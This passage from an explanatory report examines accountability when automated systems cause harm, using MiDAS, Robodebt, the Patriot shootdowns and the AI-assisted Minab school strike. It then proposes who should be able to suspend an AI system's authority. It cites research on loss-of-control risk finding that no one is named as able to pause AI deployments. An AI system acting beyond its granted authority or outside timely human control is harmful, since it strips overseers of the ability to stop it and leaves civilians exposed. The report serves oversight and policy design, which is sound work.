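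By then the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The government repaid the money, settled a class action for A$112 million in 2020, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In 2024 the public service's own inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct. The government had designed the scheme itself, so no supplier was at the centre of this case.

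MiDAS and Robodebt were both rule-based systems, not models that had learned from data, so their false fraud findings and false debts can't be used to estimate how often a modern AI system errs. But the organisations running them removed staff from the decision, made claimants prove their innocence, and treated successful appeals as isolated cases, and an agency using a language model can do the same.

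AI would make some of the repair harder. A single written rule had produced the debts in Australia, so the government could find nearly everyone it had wronged, and one test case could discredit the rule. A language model may misread one claimant's medical report and overlook another's payslip, so a ruling on the first error wouldn't settle the second.

Old failures can also carry over into new systems through data. Raso criticises advocates of "responsible AI" for treating harm as a future problem, separate from the algorithmic systems governments already have, even though new tools draw on those systems' records. If Michigan had trained a fraud detector on its uncorrected files, for example, the detector would have learned from tens of thousands of false findings.

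### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system can shoot down aircraft and missiles. Ballistic missiles leave Patriot crews little time to react, so the Army designed the system to operate mostly automatically and trained crews to trust it.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but the training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board also found that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radar missiles were too broad, that the battery lacked communications that could have given it a better picture of the airspace, and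 that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

An investigator won't find a single cause of this accident. Porter and colleagues suggest a more useful test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Several people's acts and omissions can meet this test, which is one way to describe the problem of many hands. Meeting the test doesn't make anyone blameworthy or liable. English health service guidance tells safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame, but Porter and colleagues object that nobody can understand an accident without referring to causes.

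After the Tornado's loss, commanders told crews to keep their launchers on standby, which should have prevented another automatic shot. But according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a battery's software was still set to fire automatically on 2 April, when a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire, and the system launched. The apparent missile was a US Navy F/A-18, and its pilot, Nathan White, died. The Army had withdrawn the system's authority to fire in a way that a single order could reverse, and the officer who gave that order may not have realised it would do so.

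The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance and published a summary in 2005. It found that the automatic approach suited heavy missile attacks, but the war had involved nine missile engagements amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control and changes to software, displays and training. It also noted that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in many earlier exercises. The Army therefore knew about part of the problem before the war, but the crews had a minute to act and could do little about it.

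### The school in Minab

The missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, is the hardest case to judge because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The death toll is also uncertain. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties and tried to identify the victims by name, counts at least 157 dead. Earlier reports put the toll at 175, and Iranian state media put it at 182.

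There is good evidence that the United States hit the school and that the military's record of the site was out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment, finished within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame in July, though the regional commander, Admiral Cooper, has testified that the attack "correlated" with a US one. The military's preliminary investigation found that its record of the site was out of date, and a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), supports that finding.

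Accounts of what people knew before the strike rest on anonymous sources. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Cohen's sources allege that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. If that is right, the decisive failure was a decision by commanders who had been told of the risk.

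AI's part is in dispute. The Maven system was certainly in use. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's AI chief, who said in March that it had combined intelligence from many sources, identified the best unit for a strike and proposed how to carry it out. Accounts of what it did at Minab conflict:

- **Reliance on AI.** Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that it identified heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as one of several failures, along with the old record and compressed timelines, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.
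- **Maven's recommendation.** Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials deny that Maven selects targets independently and say that commanders make the decisions (The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* relays the denial).
- **Claude's role.** The Decoder says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic denied that Claude drew up target lists, in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*.
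- **No AI error at all.** Former officials and others told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the base had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. On this account, reviewers would also have looked at it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and software that compares old and new images might have caught the change.

These accounts are partly compatible. Maven could have recommended a site that analysts had wrongly listed years earlier. Software might also have contributed without choosing the site, if it produced targets faster than staff could check them. The public evidence that the outdated record was a cause is much stronger than the evidence for either claim about the software. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but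 that doesn't show how much that person relied on Maven.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to similar US errors in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. Such strikes can happen without a new targeting system. But "humans, not AI" poorly describes a human decision about how much checking an AI-assisted process needed.

The full inquiry may not settle the matter either. When asked about a deadly strike in February 2024, the US military said it could not tell whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning, according to Airwars. The damage assessment's third stage, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike, had not begun by early July. One official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage. Other sources said the two could have run together, and that leaders wanted to avoid another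 embarrassing assessment. The investigators submitted their findings in April. The findings were still secret as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

Across the four cases, the answers look like this:

| Case | Who chose the depth of integration | Who knew of the problem | Who could have stopped it | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | The agency's leaders | Claimants' lawyers, by early 2015 at the latest | The agency's leaders | Claimants, then taxpayers |
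| Robodebt | Ministers and senior officials | Government lawyers from 2014, tribunal members from 2017 | Ministers and department heads | Benefit recipients, then taxpayers |
| Patriot | The Army's designers and commanders | People who had seen identification fail in exercises | Commanders, and the Tornado crew's attackers for about a minute | Three airmen and their families |
| Minab | The Pentagon and the regional command | An analyst in 2019 and, allegedly, senior commanders | Commanders and target reviewers | Pupils, staff and their families |

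The people with the most power to stop each system worked for the organisation that had chosen to rely on it. Stopping it would have meant admitting the choice was wrong, or giving up savings or speed.

### Who is legally liable

**The state** usually has the widest responsibility in principle but strong defences in court. Under the law of war, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations. UN-backed experts have cited the school attack among possible US war crimes, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. But the United States can be sued for damages only where it consents, and the statute that generally allows negligence claims against it excludes those arising from wartime combat or from injuries in foreign countries. Victims' families may receive a voluntary payment instead.

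**Contractors** can share some of this protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter, the US Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned of dangers known to it but not to the government.

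This defence is hard to apply to AI. Nobody can write a precise specification for everything a general-purpose model will do, so a provider may have trouble meeting the first condition. The third condition rewards a provider for disclosing dangers, but it covers only those the provider actually knew about, which weakens the incentive to look for more.

A different defence protects suppliers when their products are used in combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the United States and the companies behind the ship's combat system. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. A lawsuit over Minab against Palantir or Anthropic would probably face the same defence, even if the families could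 show that the software was at fault.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable if forces under their effective control commit a crime and the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The doctrine covers AI failures poorly because there may be no underlying crime. Software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, and an honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime by anyone.

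A commander who personally approves a strike is responsible for that decision, whatever the software recommended. If investigators confirm that warnings were bypassed, that would bear on the commander's responsibility. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Such a failure would be a violation by the state, but convicting an individual also requires proof of their state of mind. International tribunals have sometimes accepted recklessness towards civilians as sufficient, while the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

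Operators and caseworkers can face discipline for neglecting their duties. After the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people and charged none with a crime. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, it punished nobody. An operator who followed procedure under time pressure will often have a good defence, and should have one. Blaming the operator for automation bias makes little sense if the command had trained the crew to trust the machine.

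Victims may therefore have nobody they can successfully sue. Legislators could change this by creating a compensation fund that pays without proof of fault, or by requiring contractors to share the cost. Claimants in Michigan and Australia got money mainly because they could sue their own governments. People living near a foreign target usually can't sue the government that strikes it, so withdrawing a failing system early matters even more for them.

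### Who may reduce a system's authority

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for the people in AI companies who have the power to withdraw an AI system's authority. They modeled a generic company that runs coding agents internally, using enacted regulation and developers' published safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards (the reports that accompany new models). They found one named authority that could expand a deployment, by allowing temporary use before an audit, but none that could reduce it. They also found no one named as having the power to pause, restrict or reroute an AI system.

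Carlucci and colleagues examined public documents, not companies' internal practice, and they stress that undisclosed owners may exist. They didn't study public agencies, but government rules can leave a similar gap. The EU's AI Act and OMB's M-25-21 both require an organisation to stop using a system in some circumstances, but a duty on an organisation doesn't settle which official gives the order.

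A deployer should settle that before launch, together with the events that trigger a reduction. The four failures suggest some:

| Trigger | Immediate reduction | Condition for restoring access |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find too many errors in a random sample of decisions | The system may draft adverse decisions but not issue them | A new sample meets the limit, and someone outside the programme has checked it |
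| A tribunal or government lawyer finds the method unlawful | Staff stop using the method for everyone | Independent legal advice or new legislation supports it |
| A weapon misidentifies a friendly or civilian object | Operators must fire manually in the situations where the error could recur | Testers reproduce the error and show that the fix works |
| A strike relied on an outdated record | Planners suspend other targets with records of similar age or origin | Analysts confirm each target from a current, independent source |

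As with the pass mark for a test, agencies should write these limits down in advance.

One named official, or a deputy when that official is off duty, should be able to suspend the system at any hour it runs without asking permission. The official shouldn't manage the programme or depend on its manager for promotion. Formal independence may not be enough. Cohen reports that the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after the agency's assessment of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted the president. Anyone who saw that would hesitate to suspend a system the White House had praised, so any suspension should also go automatically to an inspector general or legislative committee.

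An order to withdraw an AI system's authority also has to arrive in time. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a valid control fails if monitoring or intervention is too slow, and their model assumes a 30-minute delay before monitoring catches a problem. That delay may be harmless when a system is drafting a letter, but an agent that can issue 1,000 payment stops a minute needs a software limit that halts it automatically.

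**A manual fallback.** Suspending an AI system can also do harm. Troops without missile defence may die, and a benefits office without its assistant may pay people late. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a month and has seven reviewers who each work 150 hours a month. If a claim takes 45 minutes to decide by hand, they can decide only 1,400 a month, and the backlog grows by 8,600. Officials facing that backlog will be tempted to leave a faulty system running.

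The agency can avoid the dilemma by withdrawing only the authority that caused the harm. The system could keep approving straightforward claims, but only a person could refuse one, and existing payments could continue in the meantime. Some people would receive money they weren't entitled to, and the agency should estimate that cost beforehand. It should also practise the fallback, because removing a system can be slow, as it was after the federal order to stop using Claude.

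The person who suspends a system should also preserve its records, including the model version, the data it used, its output, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. The EU requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but MiDAS issued false findings for almost two years. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence for most of those findings. When a military command approves a target, it should record whether and how AI contributed, because nobody may be able to reconstruct this later.

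**Notice.** The agency should contact everyone the fault may have affected, including people who never appealed. A message to an online account isn't enough, as Michigan showed. The notice should explain what went wrong and how the agency will correct it, and the agency should stop collecting disputed money until it has made the correction. After a strike, a command can seldom contact every family directly, but it can publish an unclassified account of what happened. About two dozen Democratic senators have asked for such an account of the Minab strike.

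**Restoring access.** As with any increase in access, someone outside the programme should decide when the system gets its authority back, and should restore it in stages. Fixing the component that failed may not be enough. The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that the regional command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since Minab. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and staff have strengthened their reviews. Adding AI could be a sensible response to a stale record, because software can compare thousands of old and new images. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so an error it flags stays there until a person fixes it.

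Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". By that standard, people outside the offices that made Maven's changes need to test them. They could give the updated system the records for Minab as they stood on 27 February, mixed with those of several hundred other sites, and see whether it flags the school and whether the reviewers then take it off the list.
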